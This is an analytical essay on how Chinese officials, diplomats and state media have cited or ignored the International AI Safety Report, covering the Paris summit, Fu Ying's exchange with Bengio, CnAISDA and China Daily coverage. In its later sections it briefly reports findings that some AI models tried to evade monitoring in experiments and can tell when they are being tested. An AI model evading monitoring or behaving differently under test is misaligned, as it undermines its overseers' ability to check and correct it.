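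Xi did name other AI events, initiatives and organizations. He began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the American meeting that gave the field its name, so he was willing to credit foreign scientists. He then listed the Global AI Governance Initiative, the UN resolution on capacity-building that China had sponsored, the Capacity-Building Action Plan, a scheme for international cooperation on applying AI, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. He spoke of the UN's "important role" in global governance but named none of its AI bodies, although the UN Scientific Panel issued its preliminary report that same month.

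At the foreign ministry's briefing on 17 July, a reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, asked how WAICO would relate to the UN's platforms for governing AI. Lin Jian, the spokesman, replied that China was committed to working "under the UN framework" and mentioned the capacity-building resolution, the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals. He didn't mention the UN Scientific Panel, which China supports, even though the question was about UN platforms. We therefore can't infer what the ministry thinks of the British-commissioned Report from his failure to mention it at the same briefing.

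The eleventh point of the conference's own statement supports the UN Scientific Panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name. The statement also calls for leading AI companies to build guardrails into their models and warns that frontier AI could threaten power grids, finance and transport. The Report discusses cyberattacks too, but the statement gives no source for its warnings.

Lin's briefing is also a reason to be cautious about treating state newspaper articles as evidence of the government's position. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about a China Daily video on the South China Sea that had offended the Philippines, Lin said that it was "not an act of the government" and declined to comment, even though China Daily is a state newspaper.

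### Do officials cite scientific reviews at all?

Official silence on the Report is informative only if Chinese officials usually cite documents of this kind, and China's AI policy texts suggest that they do not. The Global AI Governance Initiative, the Capacity-Building Action Plan and the Global AI Governance Action Plan all discuss climate change, yet none mentions the IPCC, of which China is a member. The comparison is limited because climate is a side issue in these texts, but it does show that they do not routinely support their claims with scientific assessments, even ones that governments have approved.

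The texts refer instead to political documents, usually earlier ones from the same source. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, opened his speech to ministers in Shanghai with Xi's Initiative and called it a "blueprint" for global AI governance. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, referred to both the Initiative and the Action Plan at a press conference a year later (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Similarly, a statement on AI from a Chengdu meeting of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, begins by recalling APEC's own vision, roadmap and AI initiative (APEC, 2026).

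Chinese officials do credit outside experts in at least one place, the OPCW. In *中国代表团在禁化武组织第108届执理会议题8“新兴技术”下的发言*, a statement on emerging technologies from the first half of 2025, the Chinese delegation welcomed the start of the organisation's expert working group on AI and praised Morocco for holding the OPCW's first international conference on the subject. Later that year, in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, the delegation expressed appreciation for a report by OPCW staff on a June training workshop in Shanghai that China had organised with the OPCW, which it said made "important recommendations" (重要建议) for further work on AI governance.

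So the foreign service can praise an expert document on AI risk, but the two cases differ from the Report. China is a party to the chemical weapons treaty and sits on the council it was addressing, and the staff report concerned an event in China. Diplomats thank organisers out of courtesy, especially when their own government is one of them. Neither statement shows that a ministry would cite an independent review of the literature, and evidence from AI diplomacy and one treaty body is too limited to support a general rule about Chinese ministries.

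### What Australia and India did

Australia is a useful comparison because, like China, it has a nominee on the panel and has never hosted one of the summits. Its industry department has a web page for the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, as it had for the previous one. On the new page, the department names Liming Zhu of the national science agency as Australia's panel member and says that uncertainty about AI's progress up to 2030 makes good risk management more important. It publicises the report and describes the writers as independent experts, but does not say that the government accepts their conclusions.

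China could do the same with a short page on the science ministry's website that names Zeng Yi and links to the British summary in Chinese. This would take little effort and commit Beijing to nothing. The two searches under the current Chinese title found no such page. Australian officials have an easier job because they can link to the full text in their own language.

India went further than Australia in one respect, as its minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. But writing one is part of the summit host's role, and it does not show whether Indian ministries have since used the Report in their own policies. China has not hosted a summit in the series, so there has been no similar occasion to ask a Chinese minister for a foreword.

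Two countries are too few to establish a norm, but they show that a government can easily acknowledge the Report in public. China's silence is therefore a choice or an omission, not a result of the panel's format.

### Disapproval, indifference, habit or the UN

Disapproval is the least supported explanation. None of the texts criticises the Report, and China was still on the panel in February 2026, after the United States had left. The authorities have also welcomed the Report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. Concordia AI's account of the 2025 World AI Conference lists him as a keynote speaker at the main forum and a participant in a safety session run by CnAISDA. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told that session that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent scientist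 who warns about loss of control, met a vice-minister of science and technology and Shanghai's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo.

Chinese officials may find it easier to welcome a famous scientist than to approve a document the British government owns. The Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "exclusive groups", and Xi's speech objects to countries that put their own security above that of others. But the Initiative predates the Report, and both texts appear to target American restrictions on technology. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, described WAICO in the DigiChina collection as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She gave the Global Partnership on AI as her example, so counting the Report among those bodies would be a guess.

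Indifference to the Report is harder to rule out. Officials cannot be indifferent to AI safety itself, at least since Xi's speech, but that change is recent. According to Concordia AI, official accounts of the main sessions at the November 2025 World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Chinese specialists did notice the Report, and Liu and Yuan at Fudan University published their commentary three weeks after the 2026 edition appeared. Officials may still see no need for it, because think tanks under their own ministries can brief them in Chinese on models and laws they already know. The Report is a long document in English with a short summary in imperfect Chinese. Nothing in the public record shows whether any serving minister has read it.

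Habit explains the most evidence. Ministries cite Xi's Initiative because Xi proposed it, and repeating it shows that a policy follows his. Habit also explains why the texts mention the IPCC as little as they mention Bengio, and why Xi and Lin Jian could discuss the UN at length without naming its scientific panel. But it isn't the full explanation, because officials have named outside expert bodies in the Action Plan, in the 2026 chair's statement and at the OPCW.

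In all those cases, China is a full member of the organisation to which the body belongs. Most of these bodies are part of the UN or, like the OPCW, are based on a treaty. The Action Plan also names the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which are outside the UN but give China a national seat and a vote. China's nominee to the Report's panel can only comment. China's preference for the UN is thus part of a broader preference for institutions that give the Chinese state formal rights, and the Report gives it very few.

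Zeng Yi, the government's nominee to Bengio's panel, has also recommended building shared AI safety institutions around the UN rather than the panel. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, a forum run by China's main internet regulator, released a report on AI safety that he had led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Zeng held positions at the conference, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Beijing safety institute (China Daily, 2025). About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report. They wrote that AI could threaten human survival, which is stronger language than most ministries use. They also objected that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border testing of frontier models, and proposed a system of evaluations, early warnings and emergency procedures centred on the UN.

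Whether Chinese officials leave out the Report from habit or from a preference for formal membership, the diplomatic texts not yet checked, such as those from Seoul and New Delhi, probably do not mention it either. The Safety Governance Framework is a better test because engineers and policy specialists who needed technical sources wrote it. A reference to the Report in version 2.0 would show that Chinese officials are willing to use it when they have no diplomatic position to defend.

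## What happened to the Report at the Paris summit?

The British government published the January 2025 edition twelve days before the Paris summit so that the governments meeting there could draw on it. Neither the summit statement nor the official summary of the speech by China's representative, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, mentions it. The best-documented Chinese comment on the Report that week came from Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua University. On a panel with Bengio on 10 February, she thanked him for the Report and joked about its length.

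### The panel with Bengio

Bengio presented the Report in Paris on Thursday 6 February, as the events around the summit began. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) reported his warning that a frantic race between technology companies could have "harmful" effects, and linked the race to DeepSeek's cheap new model. A photo caption said the Report pushed for tighter regulation. The Report makes no policy recommendations, so that call was probably Bengio's own, but a delegate who knew the Report only from the press could easily have thought it argued for regulation.

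Four days later, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former British prime minister's think tank, hosted the panel under the title "Advancing the Science of AI Safety" as part of a forum called "Governing in the Age of AI". The other named speaker was Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who had advised the Biden administration on AI policy.

There are three accounts of the conversation, none of them a transcript. The BBC covered it as news before the summit's second day. Fu (2025) then retold parts of the panel in the first person in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, a South China Morning Post article later reposted by the Center for International Security and Strategy, the institute she leads at Tsinghua. On 15 February the center published its own version in Chinese, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), and in English,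 *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025). Both texts combine what she said on the panel with remarks from the rest of the week, including a speech at a closed-door dinner.

| Subject | BBC | Center for International Security and Strategy | Fu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Report | "very, very long"; around 400 pages in Chinese; she had not finished it | Nothing | Nothing |
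| Content of the Report | Nothing | "received much attention in China"; one sentence in it "particularly thought provoking" | The same, with the claim that she mentioned the attention on the panel |
| Name of China's safety network | A "dig" at the title of the AI Safety Institute; there are many institutes already, and "network" stresses collaboration | An answer to a question about why China has no such institute; a network lets everyone take part | A network lets every stakeholder take part |
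| Fu on open-source AI | The most effective way to prevent harm | Risky, but good for finding flaws early | The same; Chinese companies mostly prefer it |
| Bengio on open-source AI | Criminals can misuse it, though problems are easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT | Bad actors can misuse it, though problems are easier to spot | The same |

The joke appears only in the BBC's account, and the praise appears only in the versions that Fu and her institute published. The accounts are compatible, since a speaker can thank someone for a long document, admit to not having finished it and still quote a sentence from it. The publishers had different interests. A clash between a Chinese ex-ambassador and an "AI godfather" makes a news story, and the BBC put the word "clashes" in its headline, while a university institute has little reason to record that its head had not finished the report.

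The Chinese text hints at the joke by describing the panel as a lively discussion that was "serious yet not without humour" (严肃而不失幽默), while the English version has only "lively discussion". The institute also toned down Fu's remarks about China. The BBC quotes her as saying that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems". In the Tsinghua version, she says that risks have emerged as AI has spread through the economy, and that the government has issued laws and rules to deal with them.

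The praise also has weaknesses as evidence. Fu's article is the only evidence that she said any of it on the panel, and she had a motive for including it, because the BBC's story had already appeared. Her remarks on the Report come at the end of the article, after the discussion of open-source AI, so they could be a late addition meant to smooth things over, or simply a closing courtesy. The sentence she singled out, that the decisions of societies and governments will "determine which path we will take", is one that any government could accept. She did not mention any of the Report's findings about what AI systems can do or how they might cause harm.

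### Open-source AI

The only disagreement that appears in all three accounts was over open-source AI. Anyone can inspect, run and modify an open-source model, while companies such as OpenAI keep the workings of their products secret. Fu argued that outsiders find flaws in open models sooner, and that the opacity of some large companies' models is more worrying. Bengio objected that criminals get the same access as everyone else.

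Both points can be true, because publishing a model lets more people find its weaknesses, and some of them will want to exploit what they find. Which effect matters more depends on how much damage the model could do if misused, and the speakers don't discuss that in any of the accounts.

Accounts differ on how much Bengio conceded. The BBC reported that he conceded that, from a safety point of view, problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. Fu and her institute omit the comparison and report a general admission that open-source architecture makes problems easier to find. That version is more useful to China's AI companies, which Fu says mostly favour open source.

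Fu disagreed with Bengio more than with the Report. According to a review of the summit on the website of AI for Good, a programme run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the Report discusses open models at length and acknowledges the importance of open source. Fu could have quoted the Report to support part of her argument.

### A joke, a complaint or a rejection

The evidence best supports reading Fu's remark about length as a joke. She began by thanking Bengio, and half of the joke was at her own expense. The Chinese account also mentions humour, and she commended the Report in print two days later.

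Fu's remark may also have been a mild complaint, and a policymaker can reasonably find more than 200 pages too long. Impatience with the Report in Paris was not specific to the Chinese side. The review on the AI for Good site summed up the remark as "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Its author then criticised the Report more severely than Fu did in any of the accounts, calling it "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach to safety.

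Nothing in the three accounts supports the third reading, that Fu was rejecting the people who wrote the Report. She is not on record as raising its British ownership, its mostly Western writers or the UN's claim to the job, all of which she could have used against them. She counted China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration among its contributions to AI safety, and said that Chinese scientists were "broadly aligned" with their foreign peers. One of those scientists, Andrew Yao, is at her university and advised on the Report. She criticized the United States most harshly, writing that its efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation".

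Fu's "dig" at the AI Safety Institute comes closest to an attack on the Report's British side, because the institute housed part of the secretariat. But the BBC doesn't quote it. According to Tsinghua, somebody had asked Fu why China had no such institute, and explaining why China chose a different word was bound to involve some comparison with the British institute.

Fu, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, spoke for herself. In Paris she led a group of Chinese scholars, as China Daily (2025) described them when they met French journalists on the Wednesday, while Zhang led the official delegation. She is still well connected, and she has worked on AI for years. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that she led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019 and that her center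 holds long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Her remarks show that a person close to Chinese policymaking felt free both to tease Bengio about the Report and to recommend it, but not what the foreign ministry thought.

The remark sounded harsher in later retellings. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* described "veiled jabs" at Bengio, and the page count changed from the BBC's "around 400" to "more than 400".

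### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network whose name Fu had explained on the Monday, held its launch event on the Tuesday. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), over 60 experts took part, more than 150 people registered at the venue and over 140,000 watched online. The institute, part of Tsinghua, was one of the organisers. Its dean, Xue Lan, introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent "the Chinese side" in dealings with other such institutes. He presented it as a way of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative.

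The British and American institutes test AI models, while CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three research laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and two think tanks under the industry ministry. Four months after the launch, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget. The website was only in English, and the contact address was at Tsinghua. They concluded that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and noted that it gave Beijing a way to discuss the most advanced AI outside the UN, the venue Beijing usually prefers.

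The network's English name varied throughout the week. The BBC reported that Fu called it the "AI Development and Safety Network", while her article called it the "AI Safety and Development Network". The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that "safety" may come first in English to reassure foreigners, and "development" first in Chinese to suit domestic priorities. Carelessness is at least as likely, since the organisers' own English page uses one order in the headline and the other in the final paragraph.

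The association's relation to the government was just as loosely defined. The organisers claimed "the support of the Chinese government", and MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* called it "semi-governmental". Concordia AI noted at the time that no government representative had publicly endorsed it. An official of the state planning agency publicly endorsed it that July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The endorsement confirmed government support, but did not establish whether CnAISDA can commit the government to anything. Xue's claim that it represents the Chinese side came from the association itself.

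Yao, one of the Report's senior advisers, gave a speech at the launch, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where the Report's panel member Zeng Yi works, is a member of the association. But the organisers' long summary of the day does not mention the Report. According to the summary, Yao talked about DeepSeek, the growth of safety research in China and a consensus that the international scientific community had reached.

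CnAISDA also circulated a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reproduce. The first point makes the UN the central platform for consultation and gives the safety institutes a role in sharing good practice. The third calls on scientists and governments to "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to provide early warning of systems that could threaten human existence. The fifth proposes expert panels to identify and assess AI risks worldwide. None of the six points mentions the Report, an assessment of AI risks that an international group of experts had published two weeks earlier, with three prominent Chinese scientists among its advisers.

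This may not have been a snub. The English text of the fifth point uses the word "assessment", but the Chinese has 测试评估, "testing and evaluation", which suggests a group that examines AI systems directly, whereas the Report reviews existing research. The third point is harder to explain this way, because it overlaps with the Report's purpose of describing where scientists agree and disagree about risk.

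Zeng was also in Paris. In *Paris AI Summit* (ap Dafydd, 2025), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, he criticised companies that choose not to talk about ethics and safety, and argued that developers can build powerful AI and still keep it safe. CGTN introduced him by his post at the Academy and his membership of a UN advisory body. The short clip it broadcast does not mention the Report or his place on its Expert Advisory Panel, whose members undertake to promote the Report's findings at home.

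### Zhang Guoqing's speech

China sent a much more senior official to Paris than the vice-minister it had sent to Bletchley in 2023. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced on 7 February that Zhang, a member of the 24-person Politburo, would visit France from 9 to 12 February as Xi's special representative and vice premier (*President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). Concordia AI saw this as a significant step up, though China may have sent someone more senior partly because France was the host. Zhang met President Macron on 10 February, conveyed Xi's greetings and discussed the next 60 years of relations between the two countries. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative.

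Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), which the Chinese government posted on its website, summarises the speech. Zhang said that China had always taken part in global AI governance "with a highly responsible attitude" and credited Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative with offering a Chinese solution. He asked other countries to develop AI for good, innovate together, spread the benefits and improve global governance, and he invited programmers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. He spoke of safeguarding security, but the summary names no particular risks and does not mention the Report or CnAISDA.

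A search did not find the full text of the speech, so Zhang may have mentioned the Report in a passage that Xinhua left out. If he did, Xinhua's editors did not think it important enough to keep. *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), Xinhua's article on Fu's remarks, also leaves out Bengio and the Report.

### The statement

The summit's final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, does not mention the Report, although the countries at Bletchley had launched it and its writers had finished this edition with the Paris summit in mind. The statement is about two pages long and deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and help for poorer countries. The signatories acknowledge other international work on AI, from UN resolutions and UNESCO's recommendation on ethics to the G7 and G20, and commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing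 cooperation on safety. They also reaffirm their commitment to set up the UN Scientific Panel and look forward to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

China was not obviously responsible for the omission. France and India co-chaired the summit, and Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the statement dated 30 January, the day after the Report came out. The draft is almost identical to the final version and does not mention the Report either. Neither text shows which government proposed which wording, so Chinese diplomats may have influenced it earlier. But the hosts had their own reasons to leave the Report out. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction". The article also quotes a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute who found little in the draft except platitudes and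 thought Britain should consider not signing if the Americans stayed out.

Two published copies of the summit's statement list different signatories. The French presidency's version of 11 February, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists 57 countries, with Estonia appearing twice, and 15 organisations, ranging from the UN to the software company Hugging Face. The later copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, and keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Both lists include China but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

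### Britain outside a text that China had signed

The American refusal was consistent with Vice-President JD Vance's remarks at the summit, where he warned against "excessive regulation" and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (DW, 2025). Britain's position was more awkward because it had started the summits and commissioned the Report. ap Dafydd suggested that the summit text had antagonised the British government by ignoring the consensus on risks from smarter-than-human AI that countries had reached at Bletchley. This explanation comes from a correspondent reporting for a Chinese broadcaster, and the government may have had other reasons as well.

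If he was right, Britain did not sign because the statement neglected the subject of the Report. In that case, China's signature is no guide to how seriously Beijing took the Report's findings. Signing was easy for China because the statement committed it to no tests or limits on its AI companies, supported a UN panel that it already favoured, and advertised a conference in Shanghai.

China's and Britain's positions had shifted since the 2023 Bletchley summit, where China was a controversial guest and both countries signed the declaration that led to the Report. In Paris, China signed the summit's declaration along with India, Japan and all 27 members of the EU, while the United States and Britain, the Report's sponsor, did not. A Chinese official asked about the Report after February 2025 could reply that the summit had agreed on a scientific panel at the UN and that Britain had not signed.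 That reply would be hard to rebut briefly, though slightly unfair, since the commitment to the panel comes from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted.

The signatories also promised to align efforts on AI governance and avoid duplication. Anyone who thought one international scientific review of AI was enough could now quote that promise, although it did not refer to the Report. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a few European government officials were so disappointed with Paris that they considered asking for an end to the summits and a focus on existing bodies, including the UN Scientific Panel. India went ahead with the next summit, and Bengio's team had a new edition of the Report ready for it. China was still among the countries that had nominated an expert.

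## How have Chinese state media covered the Report?

Searches turned up one article about the Report in Chinese state media, which China Daily published in English on 14 February 2026, eleven days after the second full edition came out. They found no Chinese-language story about any edition in Xinhua, People's Daily or Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. Five English-language articles in state outlets about the Paris summit do not mention the Report.

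The finding on Chinese-language coverage is weak. The searches used both Chinese titles on the British government's 2025 summary, but they reached few Chinese web pages from 2024 and 2025, and only one search covered Global Times. A Chinese headline could also easily have left out the Report's name, as China Daily's "Experts examine AI's potential risks" did, which would make the story harder to find. A Chinese story from May 2024 or January 2025 may well exist.

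### Four moments

Chinese experts worked on each edition, which gave editors in Beijing an obvious angle. Foreign newsrooms used it. In May 2024 the Jersey Evening Post reported that experts from 30 countries, "including the UK, US and China", had carried out the study. Associated Press' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* (2025) said that 30 countries backed the new edition and called it "rare cooperation" between the United States and China. "Backed" is too strong, since the Report disclaims any government's endorsement, but a state outlet could have repeated this flattering description.

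State media often collect such remarks. Xinhua's Chinese-language feature on the July 2026 World AI Conference quotes at least 13 foreign officials, academics and journalists praising China's AI policies or achievements.

Timing may have limited coverage in January 2025. The Report appeared on Lunar New Year's Day, when Chinese newsrooms run on small holiday shifts, and its Chinese summary came late. The May 2024 edition did not come out during a holiday, but it had a lower profile and its Chinese summary was also late.

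China Daily published an article on AI governance on 6 February 2025, between the Report's release and the summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance links to it, apparently under the title "China shaping AI governance mechanism". The article is marked "not checked" in the table, meaning it may or may not mention the Report.

| Moment | Outlet and date | Language | The Report |
|---|---|---|---|
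| Interim report, May 2024 | Xinhua, People's Daily, Science and Technology Daily, China Daily, CGTN, Global Times | Chinese and English | No story found |
| First full edition, January 2025 | The same six outlets | Chinese and English | No story found |
| First full edition, January 2025 | China Daily, 6 February 2025 | English | Not checked |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | China Daily editorial, 11 February | English | Absent |
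| Paris summit, February 2025 | CGTN report, 12 February | English | Absent |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | China Daily Global front page, 13 February; Hong Kong edition, 14 February | English | Absent |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Xinhua on Zhang Guoqing's speech | English | Absent |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Xinhua on Fu Ying's remarks | English | Absent |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | China Daily, 14 February | English | Subject |
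| Second full edition, February 2026 | Xinhua, People's Daily, Science and Technology Daily, CGTN, Global Times | Chinese and English | No story found |

The searches found no outlet that cited the Report in passing, for example to support a figure in an article about something else. Title searches are most likely to miss such mentions, so the table probably undercounts them.

### China Daily on the Paris summit

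China Daily's *Cooperation vital to keep the genie in the bottle* (2025) appeared on the second day of the Paris summit, thirteen days after the Report. The editorial welcomes the talks but complains about slow progress before them, describing the outcomes of the first two summits, "held in London and Seoul", as "only symbolic". The first summit had launched the Report and the interim edition was ready for the second, so taken literally, the phrase dismisses the Report along with the summits' declarations. But the writers mistakenly place the first summit, held at Bletchley Park, in London, and they probably did not have a scientific review in mind, so the phrase is weak evidence of what they thought of the Report.

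The editorial then lists China's contributions: the Global AI Governance Initiative, which it calls "a Chinese solution"; the UN resolution on capacity-building that China proposed; and a joint declaration with France from May 2024. It also says "the science, solutions and standards that shape AI" should come out of international collaboration. The Report, which had Chinese contributors, was a good example of such collaboration on the science, but the editorial does not use it.

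Two days later the Initiative led the front page of the paper's global edition. *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025) began with the American refusal to sign the summit statement and argued, citing analysts, that this gave the Initiative "greater relevance". Cao quoted only two analysts, and neither discussed how the summit affected the Initiative. Yasir Habib Khan, who heads an institute in Pakistan, praised China's attention to developing countries. Andy Mok of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, talked about DeepSeek, in a remark that Cao took from an opinion piece on CGTN's website.

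Cao does not mention that Britain also refused to sign. The story contrasts an "America first" policy with a China that shares its technology, and a second refusal, from a country with different concerns, would have complicated that contrast. CGTN's correspondent, ap Dafydd, reported both refusals and mentioned Bletchley. So state outlets could cover the British side of the story that week, though none of the five pieces mentioned the Report.

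A shorter version, Cao (2025), *China pursues AI to benefit all*, ran in Hong Kong the next day. The Hong Kong editors cut Khan's remark that China's emphasis on national sovereignty lets emerging economies keep control of their data. The story is otherwise the same, so it should not count as a second decision to leave the Report out.

Both China Daily pieces needed an example of what China had done for AI safety, and both used Xi's proposal, the Initiative. The ministries' texts follow the same pattern. An editor at a Party-supervised newspaper takes no risk by crediting Xi and has little reason to look for another example. The Initiative did not strictly replace the Report, because it is a set of political principles and the Report is a review of evidence, and a newspaper could easily mention both.

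### A seminar in Washington

The one article about the Report, *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), covers a seminar that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held on 10 February 2026. Xu was reporting from Washington, so the idea for the story may well have come from the newspaper's bureau there and not from editors in Beijing. The article is therefore weaker evidence of an official decision to promote the Report, though the editors were willing to print it.

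Xu quotes three people, none of them Chinese. Xu quotes Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Report, four times, and Stephen Casper, who spoke about technical safeguards, three times, briefly. The one quotation from Bengio says that the pace of AI progress raises "daunting challenges" and that working with other experts left him "hopeful". Xu does not name Zeng Yi, China's nominee on the panel, or Yao, Zhang or Ng.

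Xu's only mention of China's part in the Report is that more than 100 experts contributed, "nominated or supported by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China". Like the British government's 2025 Chinese-language summary, this doesn't distinguish the nominated panel from the contributors whom Bengio chose. A reader would think that Beijing had more influence on the text than it did.

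Xu also understates Britain's role. He mentions the United Kingdom only as the location of the 2023 summit, and describes the Bletchley Declaration as "directly laying the foundation" for the series. The article does not mention that the British government commissioned the Report or that its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. Both facts were easy to find in a short IISD notice and in the Chinese press release that PR Newswire distributed. Without them, the Report looks like the joint work of the 28 countries that signed the Declaration.

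Xu also leaves out the American withdrawal, listing the United States among the signatories at Bletchley without mentioning that its name had disappeared from the panel's list by the time of the seminar. The omission is odd for a newspaper that had led its front page with an American refusal a year before. Perhaps nobody at the seminar raised the withdrawal, or perhaps a Washington correspondent writing up a friendly event did not want to mention it.

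### Which findings, and for what

The press release from Bengio's office, which PR Newswire carried in English, gives six highlights:

- rapid gains in capabilities, including gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions;
- fast but uneven adoption, with at least 700 million weekly users;
- more incidents involving deepfakes;
- stronger safeguards on some models because of concerns about biological weapons;
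- criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks;
- better safeguards that still fail, partly because some models can tell when someone is testing them.

Xu touches on the last of these, through Casper's remarks on layers of defence, and skips the other five.

Xu selects findings about governance and China. These include the Report's point that harm from AI often crosses borders, a warning about open-weight models, China's 24.2 per cent share of the world's notable models in 2024, and its coverage of Chinese safety rules and company commitments. Xu also reports that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have helped narrow the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases.

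A South Korean article from the same day selected very different material from the Report. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] "인류 통제 벗어날 수도"…세계 석학들이 보낸 적색 경보* (2026), whose headline warns that AI "may escape human control", reports that some models outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, that models have tried to evade monitoring in experiments, and that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The article has its own slant, crediting the experts with the message that safety must come before profit, a policy view that the Report avoids. It still gives a much better idea of what the Report covers.

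Xu slants the article towards international coordination, writing in the second paragraph that "both the report and participants" had highlighted an urgent need for it. The quotations do not support this. Clare talks about giving governments a shared evidence base and about how much more data the writers now have, and ends by urging policymakers to understand the situation better. Casper talks about safeguards and says the main bottlenecks for open models are "risk management and risk governance", but he does not say that governments should manage those risks together.

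Xu also quotes the Report's passage on harm crossing borders. Such harm is a good reason for governments to coordinate, and most people who work on AI policy would agree. But the Report only describes the harm, and the call to coordinate is Xu's. Xu later notes that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations, which fits poorly with the article's opening. The article then presents the Chinese framework and the companies' pledges as examples of the coordination it calls for, although both are domestic measures.

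Xu could have cited Bengio, who did call for coordination. In an interview with Transformer at the launch (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), he said that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest" and compared it with managing nuclear risks. Transformer made clear that he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair of the Report, but Xu's article attributes the argument to the Report itself.

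### Before and after Paris

China Daily was more positive about Bletchley in 2026 than in 2025. The 2025 editorial called the early summits' outcomes "only symbolic", while in 2026 Xu called the Bletchley Declaration a "landmark" and traced the Report back to it. Xu did not mention the Global AI Governance Initiative, which had dominated the newspaper's coverage of the Paris summit.

The difference in tone may not reflect a change of line, since the different occasions could account for all of it. The editorial gave the newspaper's view on a day when a Politburo member was representing China at the summit, and it was meant to show why China's proposals mattered. Xu was writing up a seminar about one document.

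The searches found no state-media article about the Report from before the Paris summit and one from the year after it. They reached so few Chinese pages from 2024 and 2025 that this apparent increase may only reflect a gap in the search. The one article is friendly and treats the Report as work in which China shares. That counts against the idea that state media became hostile to the Report after the summit, where China signed a statement that Britain did not.

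### Cyberattacks

The 2026 edition covers the growing use of AI in real cyberattacks. Bengio gave Transformer the example of attacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American company Anthropic. In his view, AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them.

Xu does not mention cyberattacks at all. The missing allegation against China is unremarkable, since two other accounts also left it out, but both of those did cover cyberattacks. Bengio's press release blamed "malicious actors such as criminals" and did not mention states. ZDNet Korea reported that attackers had automated 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion, probably in the same campaign, and named no country. A China Daily reporter could hardly have printed the allegation without a Chinese denial, and leaving out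 the whole subject would have been the easiest solution. It is just as possible that the seminar spent little time on cyberattacks, as Casper's subject was safeguards.

Chinese-language state media do report AI-assisted hacking when the victims are American. In a round-up of AI news for November 2026, Xinhua reported that hackers had broken into systems of the College Board, which runs the main American university entrance exam, apparently using an open-source AI tool called ARTEX. It added that the FBI had warned of attacks with the same tool on American companies and government agencies since August. Xinhua did not speculate about who the hackers were.

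### Open-weight models

The Report's warning about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is more awkward for Chinese companies, because they make several of the best-known ones. Xu quotes the warning at some length: developers cannot recall these models after release, their safeguards are "easier to remove", and misuse is harder to trace. This is franker than one might expect from a state newspaper, given that Fu Ying had defended open-source AI against Bengio in Paris a year earlier.

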